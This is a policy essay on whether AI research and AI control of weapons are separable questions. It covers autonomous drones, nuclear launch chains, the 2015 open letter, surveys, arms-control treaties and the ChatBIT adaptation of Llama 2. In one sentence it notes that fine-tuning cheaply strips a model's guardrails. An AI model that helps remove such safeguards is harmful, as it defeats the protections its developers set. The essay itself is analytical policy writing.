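# Should AI be kept out of weapons, and is that a separate question from AI research?

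## Background: from AI research to a machine that can fire

Military artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from software that predicts when an aircraft part will fail to software that steers a drone into a tank. The dispute over AI in weapons concerns a small part of that range. Much of it is about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The rest is about nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and to order or prevent a launch. Many people who support AI research would still keep AI from choosing whom to kill and from launching nuclear weapons. They see this as a limit on use that leaves research alone, but critics doubt that anyone can separate the two. Both sides rely on assumptions about how a laboratory result becomes a weapon and what people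 do while the weapon operates.

### From a research result to a use of force

Suppose a university group publishes a method for recognising objects in photographs. Its program, trained on street scenes, draws a box around each vehicle and labels it "car", "bus" or "truck". Before a program derived from this one destroys a tank, people have to make at least four decisions: to do the research, to develop a military system from it, to field that system, and to delegate authority to it. These decisions are mostly made by different people.

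At the research stage, scientists can turn down the topic or the funding, and their university can forbid the work. Image recognition is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues also class facial recognition, navigation and robotics as dual-use. They ask universities and companies to declare publicly how much overlap with weapons research they will accept. Once scientists have published a method, they have little further say over its use, because any competent engineer can rebuild it from the paper. Commercial parts can also end up in weapons. Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then crashes into a target, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that it tracks targets with a Western-built Nvidia computing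 module.

During development, a contractor's engineers turn the published method into part of a weapon. They retrain the program on aerial and infrared pictures of military vehicles, shrink it to fit a small onboard computer, and connect its output to the drone's flight controls. The engineers can refuse the assignment, and the company can refuse the contract. A supplier can also set conditions on the sale of its product, as the AI company Anthropic tried to do. According to *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing from the US Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", and the company refused two of them, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company went to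 court in March. As of April, according to the briefing, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models at a given time) inside an autonomous weapon.

Governments can also refuse at this stage. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Congress can also withhold funding.

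Fielding means issuing the finished drone to military units. The directive requires a second approval at this point, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Military lawyers must review whether the weapon complies with the law of war. Testers must show that it works against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and that it completes its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stops or requests operator input. If machine learning later changes how the system operates, it must be tested again. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons, and the law now requires the department to tell Congress about any such waiver. The directive may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered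 the Pentagon to update it within 90 days.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October review by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog. The office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's "responsible AI" tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The survey is weak evidence about weapons already in service, because it covered only ten projects and some were at an early stage.

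The last decision is whether to delegate, which means giving a system authority to act without a person's prior approval. A drone's hardware only partly determines this. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator who supervises, but its chief executive said in 2023 that when the drone finds a possible target, the operator still makes the final decision. Another unit with the same drone and different orders could let it attack without that approval. At this stage, the commander who sets the orders or the operator who has to switch the mode on can refuse.

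### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to a strike the "kill chain". Armed forces divide it differently, but five steps are enough here: find, identify, decide, strike, assess. For the drone in the example, finding means searching an area and noticing that something is there. Identifying means working out that it is an enemy tank. Someone or something then decides to attack the tank, the drone flies into it, and somebody checks what the drone hit and decides whether to send another.

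Three terms describe how much people take part in choosing and attacking targets. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the system can carry it out. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With full autonomy, or a "human out of the loop", no person takes part after the system is activated.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Full autonomy |
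|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator or drone searches | Drone searches | Drone searches |
| Identify | Software may suggest "tank"; a person checks | Software identifies; a person watches | Software identifies |
| Decide | A person approves this attack | Software decides unless the person stops it | Software decides |
| Strike | Drone may steer itself to the approved target | Drone steers itself; the person can abort | Drone steers itself |
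| Assess | A person, often from video | A person or software | Software, or a person later |

A drone can therefore use a great deal of AI and still have a human in the loop. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and pick out targets with onboard computer vision.

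The American categories are a little looser than those in the table. The Pentagon's nearest equivalent to a human in the loop is its "semi-autonomous" class, which covers weapons that attack a specific group of targets selected by an operator, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The weapon can select which tank in the formation to hit. American policy also doesn't forbid full autonomy. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service explains that a person can satisfy this by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. States dispute these definitions, along with the rival phrase "meaningful human control".

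Militaries also do much of their work with AI before any weapon is launched. Decision support is software that informs or advises a person who keeps the authority to decide, for instance by combining drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals into a list of possible targets. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which made targeting much faster. Decision support differs from delegation in who holds the authority, but the software may be identical. The same program that puts a tank on a list for an officer could send the tank's coordinates straight to a drone.

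*Defining Autonomy* (2026), Bondar and Mande's paper for the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that it still takes three to six people to hit a target in Ukraine with one small drone: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who makes the decision. The paper describes automatic target recognition as already routine there. Jamming is one reason to automate further, since a remotely piloted drone that loses its radio link usually drifts off or falls. Russia's V2U is the most autonomous drone that either side has reportedly used. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and Just Security relays reports that it can find, select and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy* is less consistent. It states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone, with Russia coming closest,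 but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because the wreckage may look the same whether the drone or its pilot chose the target.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to weapons in every column of the table. Its rule of distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

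### Older weapons that select their own targets

Machines have selected targets for decades without modern AI. In automatic mode, a warship's point-defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, uses its own radar to detect and fire at anything that approaches with the speed and course of an incoming missile. The crew switches the gun on and can switch it off, so a human is on the loop, but has very little time to intervene when a missile is close. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised autonomous systems like these from the senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle, and if they target objects rather than people.

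The Israeli Harpy, an anti-radar loitering munition in use since the early 1990s, goes further. Its operators launch it towards an area without knowing exactly where the enemy's radars are, and it searches for their emissions and dives on the source. According to Just Security, it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

The kind of target they attack keeps both weapons within narrow limits. An incoming missile or an active radar gives off a signal that a simple sensor can match against a stored pattern, and few civilian objects give off a similar one. People set the other limits by choosing the place and time. Image recognition loosens the limit on targets, because a program that can tell a bus from a truck can in principle learn to look for any object with a visible shape. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition in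 16 countries, and say that the range of targets has widened from radars to armoured vehicles and individual people.

### The nuclear launch chain

A nuclear launch also goes through a series of steps: warning, assessment, advice, decision, authentication, transmission and execution. The United States has published a good deal about its own process. Some estimate that the equipment for it consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear communications.

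Automation is best documented in the warning stage. Satellites and radars watch for missile launches, and Agahi describes the technology that detects and tracks them as semi-automated. Human operators then interpret the data and judge whether the threat is real. Two US projects would bring AI closer to this step. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine data from many sensors and find connections that analysts might miss. Both are development projects, so they do not establish that AI assesses nuclear warnings today.

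Senior officers and officials then advise the president. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* (2020) lists what the briefing covers, including the chance that nuclear weapons would achieve the objective and the diplomatic and legal consequences of using them. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) includes drafting options for the president among the possible uses of AI, along with maintenance and planning missile routes. Lin adds that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control.

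In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command reports that, if missiles were already on their way, analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. Lin writes that the national leader or leaders make this decision in every country whose arrangements are known, and that no serious proposal would give it to a computer. Several nuclear powers have pledged to keep the decision under human control.

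Authentication proves that the order is genuine. The president carries a card with a code that changes periodically. According to Gronlund (2018), the president calls the command centre in the Pentagon, reads out the code and says which attack option to use. The centre then transmits an encrypted order to the crews. Computers and radios carry the message, but publicly available information indicates that people send and receive it. According to Lin, the people in this chain must get a properly authorised order to the launchers and prevent a launch without one.

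The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which dates from the 1980s, was a partial exception. It was meant to get a launch order through to the missile forces even if a nuclear strike had killed the leadership. Accounts differ on how much of this it could do by itself, but it is usually described as leaving the final decision to a small crew of officers in a bunker.

Refusing is harder along this chain than along the path that produced the drone. Advisers may argue with the president, but once he has decided, they have to pass on the order and carry it out. Officers can question whether an order is lawful, but Congressional Research Service (2021) judges that such questions would more likely lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal. Bomber pilots and missile crews then execute the order. A bomber can turn back after take-off, but a ballistic missile guides itself once it leaves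 its silo, and no one can recall it.

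## The case for treating AI research and weapons use as separate questions

Different people decide whether to research a method, build a weapon from it, field the weapon and let it attack without asking. Anyone can therefore say yes to the research and no to the weapon. Someone who supports AI research but would never let an AI system launch a nuclear missile isn't contradicting themselves. People who call these "separate questions" often mean more than that, though, and three claims tend to run together:

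- Compatibility: one can do AI research and refuse to give AI control of weapons.
- Independence: one can judge a restriction on research without settling whether to restrict the weapons, and the other way round.
- Sufficiency: if people refuse to give AI control of weapons, AI research needs no restriction.

Compatibility is almost certainly true and Independence is partly true. Sufficiency would matter most to a legislator, and it doesn't follow from Compatibility.

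### Why compatibility does not give sufficiency

A single example is enough to establish Compatibility, and Anthropic is one. It develops frontier models and refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk because of its red lines. A government can evidently punish a developer for separating AI research from weapons use, but that doesn't make the separation impossible.

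The claim that refusing weapons work is enough to prevent the danger is much bigger, because it depends on what everyone else does. Suppose a researcher publishes a better way of recognising vehicles and turns down every weapons contractor. Her refusal doesn't stop an engineer in another country from rebuilding the method from her paper and using it in a weapon. If the danger of AI weapons was a reason to restrict her research before she refused, it is still a reason.

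Even if every state gave up AI control of weapons and kept its word, that would remove only one of the reasons for restricting AI research. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives the example of a system that helps scientists synthesise new drugs but could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins, a risk that exists whether or not armies let AI control their weapons.

The argument from Compatibility to Sufficiency therefore needs two more premises. The first is that nearly everyone capable of building the weapons will also refuse. The second is that AI research carries no other danger grave enough to justify restricting it. A person might hold both, but they would have to argue for each separately, and the second has very little to do with weapons.

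Independence holds for some arguments and fails for others. The objection that no machine should decide to kill a human being is equally strong whether or not governments license large AI models, and the worry about neurotoxins would be just as serious in a world without armies. Other arguments connect the two questions. If nobody can enforce a limit on AI weapons once the methods are public, people who want the limit have a reason to restrict publication. People who want open research have a reason to support the limit if it would spare researchers from military secrecy. Either connection, if real, refutes the strict version of Independence, but not a looser version in which the answer to one question affects the other without determining it.

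### The open letter of 2015

AI researchers made their best-known case for the separation in the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, released on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The letter is hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is control by a person who has the information, time and authority to change the outcome. The proposed ban did not cover cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, for which people make the targeting decisions. The signatories asked for no limit on AI research, and they expected AI to make battlefields safer for civilians in many ways.

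The signatories' main worry was an arms race. They judged autonomous weapons feasible within years and thought a global race almost certain if one major military power pushed ahead. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons don't need costly, hard-to-get raw materials, so the signatories expected every significant military power to mass-produce them cheaply, and the weapons to then reach the black market and, from there, terrorists, dictators and warlords. They thought such weapons ideal for assassinations and for selectively killing members of one ethnic group.

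Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of campaign groups, circulated the letter with an early count of 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories include Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. The Future of Life Institute's own page lists 34,378 signatures. The counts show that thousands of researchers held the view, but not what share of the field did, because nobody recorded who read the letter and declined to sign.

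The signatories compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and have broadly supported the treaties against them. The comparison supports Compatibility well, since nobody thinks that a chemist who opposes nerve gas has to give up chemistry. The history gives less reason to think that a profession's reluctance alone can prevent such weapons. In the First World War, chemists such as Fritz Haber led the development of poison gas, and states didn't agree to a full ban on making and keeping chemical weapons until the 1990s. The signatories seem to have recognized this, because they asked for a ban rather than relying on a pledge among researchers.

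Biology also counts against Sufficiency. Governments that renounced biological weapons still regulate work on dangerous pathogens, because a virus can escape from a laboratory even if nobody there intended to use it as a weapon. Borrowing from those rules, Klyman and Piliero propose that companies assess the risks of advanced commercial models in secure facilities before releasing them. They also propose that scientists whose system could cause a massive cyberattack meet standards like those for gain-of-function research, which gives lethal pathogens new or stronger abilities. In the same essay, they urge governments to limit how states use AI and give up trying to lock down its development, but they evidently don't think that limits on use are enough.

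In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had hosted the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, published another open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed both. The two positions are consistent, because the second letter was about dangers that a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't remove. But some prominent defenders of separating weapons use from AI research in 2015 were asking for a restriction on AI development eight years later.

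The 2015 signatories also had a more self-interested reason for wanting a ban. They feared that AI weapons would tarnish their field and cause a public backlash that cut off AI's benefits. Polls do show that many people dislike the weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2020–2021 Ipsos survey in which about 61 percent of adults across 28 countries opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons. In a later Gallup poll, described in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. Opinions changed when respondents supposed that another country was working on such weapons.

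A poll by ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute in Washington, bears more directly on whether research and use are separate questions. Of 1,976 American adults, 49 percent supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, and 21 percent favoured deployment. The 49 percent differ from the signatories in accepting research on the weapons themselves, which most of the researchers did not want to take part in.

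None of these results shows the backlash against AI in medicine or science that the letter's signatories feared. Their prediction is plausible, but it will be untested until someone asks whether people who are appalled by an autonomous weapon then want less AI research in general.

### What researchers think of military work

Surveys are a better guide than signatures to what the field as a whole thinks, because the people running them choose whom to ask. In 2019, 524 researchers who had published at the top machine-learning conferences answered questions about particular kinds of military work. They overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military applications, particularly logistics software. They had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest, and a good deal of trust in scientific and international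 organisations. These results support what the 2015 signatories claimed about their colleagues. They also show that many researchers distinguish between military uses, rather than only between civilian and military work. However, the survey predates both ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The largest recent survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), is less specific. It invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked how governments should change funding for different areas of AI, respondents clearly preferred healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. Military AI was a single category, so a researcher willing to work on planning supply convoys and one unwilling to do any military work may have given the same answer. Only about 5 percent of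 the people invited finished the questionnaire. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and researchers at defence contractors may have different views.

The same survey included an open question about what one thing about AI worried respondents most. Nearly a quarter of those who answered mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after a system has left the laboratory. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, points out that this focus matches recent calls from technology optimists to regulate the use of AI but not its development. Karanam, who did most of the coding of the answers, adds that few respondents described the misuse they had in mind. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", with researchers responsible for the science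 and everyone else for how it is applied.

But two thirds of the same respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts. That is in tension with fully separating research from weapons use, because a researcher with that responsibility can't treat a weapon built from her work as solely the army's concern. Respondents may have been thinking of companies that sell finished products, which would make the two findings more consistent. Either way, their other worries are a problem for Sufficiency, since about 9 percent named misinformation and 7 percent named jobs, and keeping AI out of weapons would address neither.

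On nuclear weapons, people who work in national security seem to agree with people who object to military AI more broadly. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of such practitioners, 96 percent agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent agreed that AI systems should not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications. People can oppose this use of AI without opposing AI, or even military AI, in general.

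### How law separates a use from the knowledge behind it

Treaties have separated research from weapons before. Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive medicine, protection or other peaceful purposes. The article doesn't list specific agents. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 classes toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as research, and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion, because the treaty bans a purpose rather than a substance or a field of knowledge.

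Under this criterion, a city may store tonnes of chlorine to treat drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army loads it into shells to poison people. The criterion also covers substances that nobody has invented yet, which a list could not do.

In both treaties, the phrase about types and quantities helps outsiders infer a purpose they cannot observe directly. A laboratory that tests gas masks could easily explain having a few grams of nerve agent, but not fifty tonnes. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits each state to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, and allows them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. So even the treaty that best separates knowledge from use restricts research a little, by limiting how much of these chemicals scientists can have.

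Software has no comparable quantity. A trained recognition program is a file that can be copied identically onto one drone or ten thousand. Its type is also a poor clue, since a program that finds delivery vans may need only retraining to find tanks. Klyman and Piliero write that no narrow capability or "mode" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. They contrast this with nuclear power, where a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade. A treaty on AI models that copied the general-purpose criterion would depend almost entirely on judging intention, which nobody can determine from a file. The 2015 signatories were alarmed that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, but that fact also weakens their comparison with chemistry.

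Other clauses in the weapons conventions carry over better. The biological convention also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use" the agents for hostile purposes, and the chemical convention covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to harm people with toxic chemicals. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly leave the recognition program alone and ban a drone designed to attack based on the program's output without anyone's approval.

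States have already treated research and weapons use as separate questions for lasers. In 1995 they agreed to a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It left surgeons and physicists free to use lasers, and armies free to use laser rangefinders. The 2015 signatories mentioned physicists' support for this ban, which is probably a closer precedent for AI than the chemical weapons ban because it doesn't depend on quantities. But autonomy can be a setting on a weapon, as it is on the Altius drone, rather than a distinct device like a blinding laser. A ban on designs would cover a drone built to have no operator, but states would also need a rule on how soldiers may use a drone whose autonomy can be switched on.

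Some existing agreements limit how countries behave rather than what technology they have. Klyman and Piliero cite the agreement on incidents at sea, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted what their navies did at close quarters but not the ships themselves. They also cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means. They think such agreements last longer as technology changes because they limit behaviour.

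The parties to the CCW endorsed this separation in 2019, when they adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One of the principles is that discussions and any policy measures under the treaty should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies, or access to them. The parties decide by consensus, so no government blocked it. However, the principles aren't binding, and this one protects only peaceful uses and applies only to what diplomats do about weapons under this treaty. A state could still restrict AI research because of neurotoxins or misinformation without going against it.

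Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate exemptions for military use and scientific research. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also doesn't apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Research and testing before a product reaches the market are exempt too, except for tests in real-world conditions.

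The Act shows that legislators can write a law that distinguishes between research, civilian products and weapons. It doesn't help anyone who wants to keep AI out of weapons, because it exempts both weapons and research. According to the preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still applies to civilian uses of military systems, such as when a company sells its military recognition system to a civilian police force. The EU's legislators didn't accept Sufficiency either, since the Act puts safety duties on companies that release the most capable general-purpose models, whether or not anyone puts those models in a weapon.

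### Limits on weapons as a protection for research

The argument for separation that matters most to scientists is that weapons could harm research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2024 that if autonomous weapons become central to national defence, governments will see machine learning and robotics as critical defence technologies and try to keep them from rivals. Governments may then restrict exports, censor publications and divide research into secret compartments. The United States has already refused visas to some Chinese researchers. As a historical warning, the paper cites Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who became the father of China's rocket programme.

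They also argue that such restrictions would not stop the weapons. The methods are already public, and a drone needs only modest hardware. Shield AI's V-Bat, a drone that can operate in swarms, uses a computing module rated at 100 trillion operations per second. American export controls at the time started at 4,800 trillion, 48 times as much. A government that restricted the most powerful chips would hamper civilian AI but barely affect the V-Bat.

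They advise regulating explicit weapons research and military datasets, and leaving basic AI research, general-purpose models and civilian hardware alone. They think the quality and scope of military training data will be the main limit on how well autonomous weapons work and how far they spread, so governments can more realistically guard those datasets, and the models trained on them, than the whole field. They want universities to review military money as carefully as money from industry, for which many require ethics training and administrative oversight, but they don't ask universities to give up military money.

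Military data could help distinguish weapons work from other AI research, much as quantities do in chemistry. A large collection of infrared pictures of enemy tanks, each labelled by model, is hard to explain by any civilian purpose. This test will sometimes fail, because soldiers post drone footage online and developers can generate artificial pictures. Some projects would also be hard to classify. If an army pays a university group to make image recognition work on partly hidden objects, the results may be useful both for self-driving cars and for finding camouflaged guns. Under the paper's proposals, each institution would have to decide such cases by rules it had published in advance.

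A more serious problem is that requiring human control, the usual limit on autonomous weapons, might not protect research at all. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the weapons will damage academic freedom whether they are highly autonomous or under strict human control, as long as they are critical to warfare and replace soldiers. An army that keeps a human in the loop for every strike can still depend on AI, and its government will still want to keep the best algorithms secret. To protect open research, states would have to limit how much their armed forces rely on such weapons, which is a far bigger demand. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also call widespread deployment likely inevitable. They concede that fully autonomous weapons might become necessary if an aggressive power refused all limits and nobody could counter its weapons by other means, though they consider that outcome far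 from guaranteed.

A second paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, starts closer to the critics' position. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), a partly different team that includes a scholar at the US Army War College, accept that the gap between civilian and military uses of AI is "unusually small". They conclude that regulators should look at what a system does. A military system would need extra oversight if it depends on machine learning with its own risks, such as failing in unfamiliar terrain, and if that machine learning helps to decide on the use of force or advises on it. This would include decision support, even with a human in the loop, but not an image-recognition method in a university laboratory, however easily someone could adapt it.

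They would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and would ban AI systems that give orders to soldiers. For research, they propose that universities and companies disclose military funding and keep military staff, models and infrastructure separate from civilian ones. Students would join classified work only by choice. Review boards like those for biosafety could examine a project's military implications without restricting basic inquiry. They also want treaties or norms to define when a data centre, a model or a researcher becomes a lawful military target, since an army that uses civilian AI may expose the people who made it to attack.

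A review board restricts research, if only lightly, because it must be able to delay or change projects to be of any use. So even these defenders of open science do not fully accept Sufficiency. They hold that basic research should stay free, but that some work near the border needs supervision because of where it may lead.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States build on the 2024 paper but go further. They want rival states to agree on "constraints on certain research trajectories" as well as on military applications. They also point out that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that told one Soviet missile from another, and that AI has nothing equivalent. Governments that can't check whether a rival has kept its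 promise about weapons may decide to restrict research.

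## The case that research and weapons use cannot be kept apart

Most critics of the separation accept that doing research and arming a machine are different decisions, but they doubt that refusing to arm machines achieves much once the research exists. Some point to the technology, some to its funders, and some to the possibility that a very capable AI system could become dangerous without anyone arming it.

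### When the model is most of the weapon

The technical objection is that a general AI model is already a military capability, so there is little weapons work left to refuse. A model that summarises legal documents can also summarise intercepted messages, and one that finds flaws in a bank's software can find them in an enemy's. Klyman and Piliero favour limits on use, but they acknowledge that "once an AI model is developed and released openly, very little can be done" to stop it from spreading. Anyone can cheaply remove a model's guardrails by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new data. Many models only one generation behind the best are free to download. Governments have little direct control over any of this, since they built only two notable machine-learning models in 2023, while companies built 51.

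The best-known case of an open model adapted for military work is ChatBIT, a system that six Chinese researchers described in a paper in June 2024. Some of them worked under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. In November, Reuters reported that they had fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model that Meta lets people download, to answer questions on military subjects. They wanted it to help process intelligence and make operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors.

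The ChatBIT case clearly shows that a developer's refusal has little effect after an open release. It is weaker evidence that a general model is already a weapon, because ChatBIT supported decisions by answering questions, and the paper did not establish that any military unit used it.

How much work it takes to turn AI research into a weapon depends on the weapon. In a cyberattack, software is nearly the whole weapon, so a model that can break into computers by itself needs little more than a target and an instruction. Intelligence analysis is similar, because the output is text for an officer to read. For a drone, engineers must still retrain a published recognition method, fit it to the weapon and test it. The technical objection to separating research from weapons use is therefore strong for cyber operations and intelligence analysis, but much weaker for weapons that must find and hit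 a physical target.

The remaining work should be even greater for nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February discussion among more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Several participants called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A model's general test scores are therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in a nuclear application. The federation lists what a government would have to test for, including false alarms, deliberate manipulation, and how well the operators and the software work together. It also proposes "firebreaks". For example, an agency that introduced a tool for maintenance could not move it closer to decisions about using weapons without new review, testing and authorisation.

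Each review gives somebody another chance to refuse, and the separation depends on those chances. But most of this work is precaution. A careful government does it to get a system it can trust, while a reckless or desperate one can skip it and connect the model to a weapon anyway. So the gap between a general model and a weapon depends partly on how careful the user is, and it is smallest for the least careful users, who worry people most.

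Klyman and Piliero respond by proposing limits on what states do, as in the agreement on incidents at sea. They also point to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which lets countries develop powerful rockets and satellites but forbids them to station nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaty also makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, and a similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their own developers. This is a good reply where states are concerned, but it does much less about a small group that downloads a model and has signed no agreement.

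The technical objection mainly weakens Sufficiency, because each open release increases the number of people who would have to refuse to build the weapons. It also weakens Independence, because anyone who wants to keep AI out of a hostile army's weapons now has to take a position on whether companies should be allowed to publish their models. Compatibility survives, since Meta's researchers could publish Llama and oppose its military use without contradicting themselves, although their opposition did not stop the Chinese researchers.

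### Military money and the choice of research

Decades before anyone could download a language model, critics argued that armed forces influence research through what they fund. On this view, a scientist who claims to have nothing to do with weapons may be working on a problem that was funded because of weapons.

Those who argue that research and weapons use cannot be kept apart can find plenty of evidence in the history of AI in the United States. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* attributes the field's early growth to military funding rather than commercial interest. Much of the money came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). One of the main recipients was John McCarthy, who helped found the field in the 1950s and set up Stanford's AI laboratory in the 1960s. McCarthy recalls the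 arrangement in *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989).

An American who wanted to study AI without military money could do so, but had very few employers to choose from. IBM closed down its AI research in 1959 and officially did none until 1983. McCarthy had heard that it stopped partly because machines as smart as people were bad for its image. The National Science Foundation thought of computers mainly as equipment for physical scientists. McCarthy could name a few exceptions, such as the Argonne laboratory, where researchers worked on automated theorem proving without ARPA's money, and the University of Texas at Austin.

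McCarthy recalled that once his laboratory had the agency's money, "they never criticized or attempted to influence what we did with it". That changed around 1970, when Congress was pressing the Pentagon to fund only research with a clear military purpose. The agency started asking what the laboratory would do for it in the next two years. It claimed to have abolished robotics because, as McCarthy put it, "we want things that go bang". McCarthy's group carried on with robotics anyway. SRI, a nearby research institute that had built an early mobile robot called Shakey, had a harder time. Overall, McCarthy thought the agency's doctrines changed much more than the work it paid for. He was not a neutral witness, since DARPA was still paying for almost all of his research in 1989.

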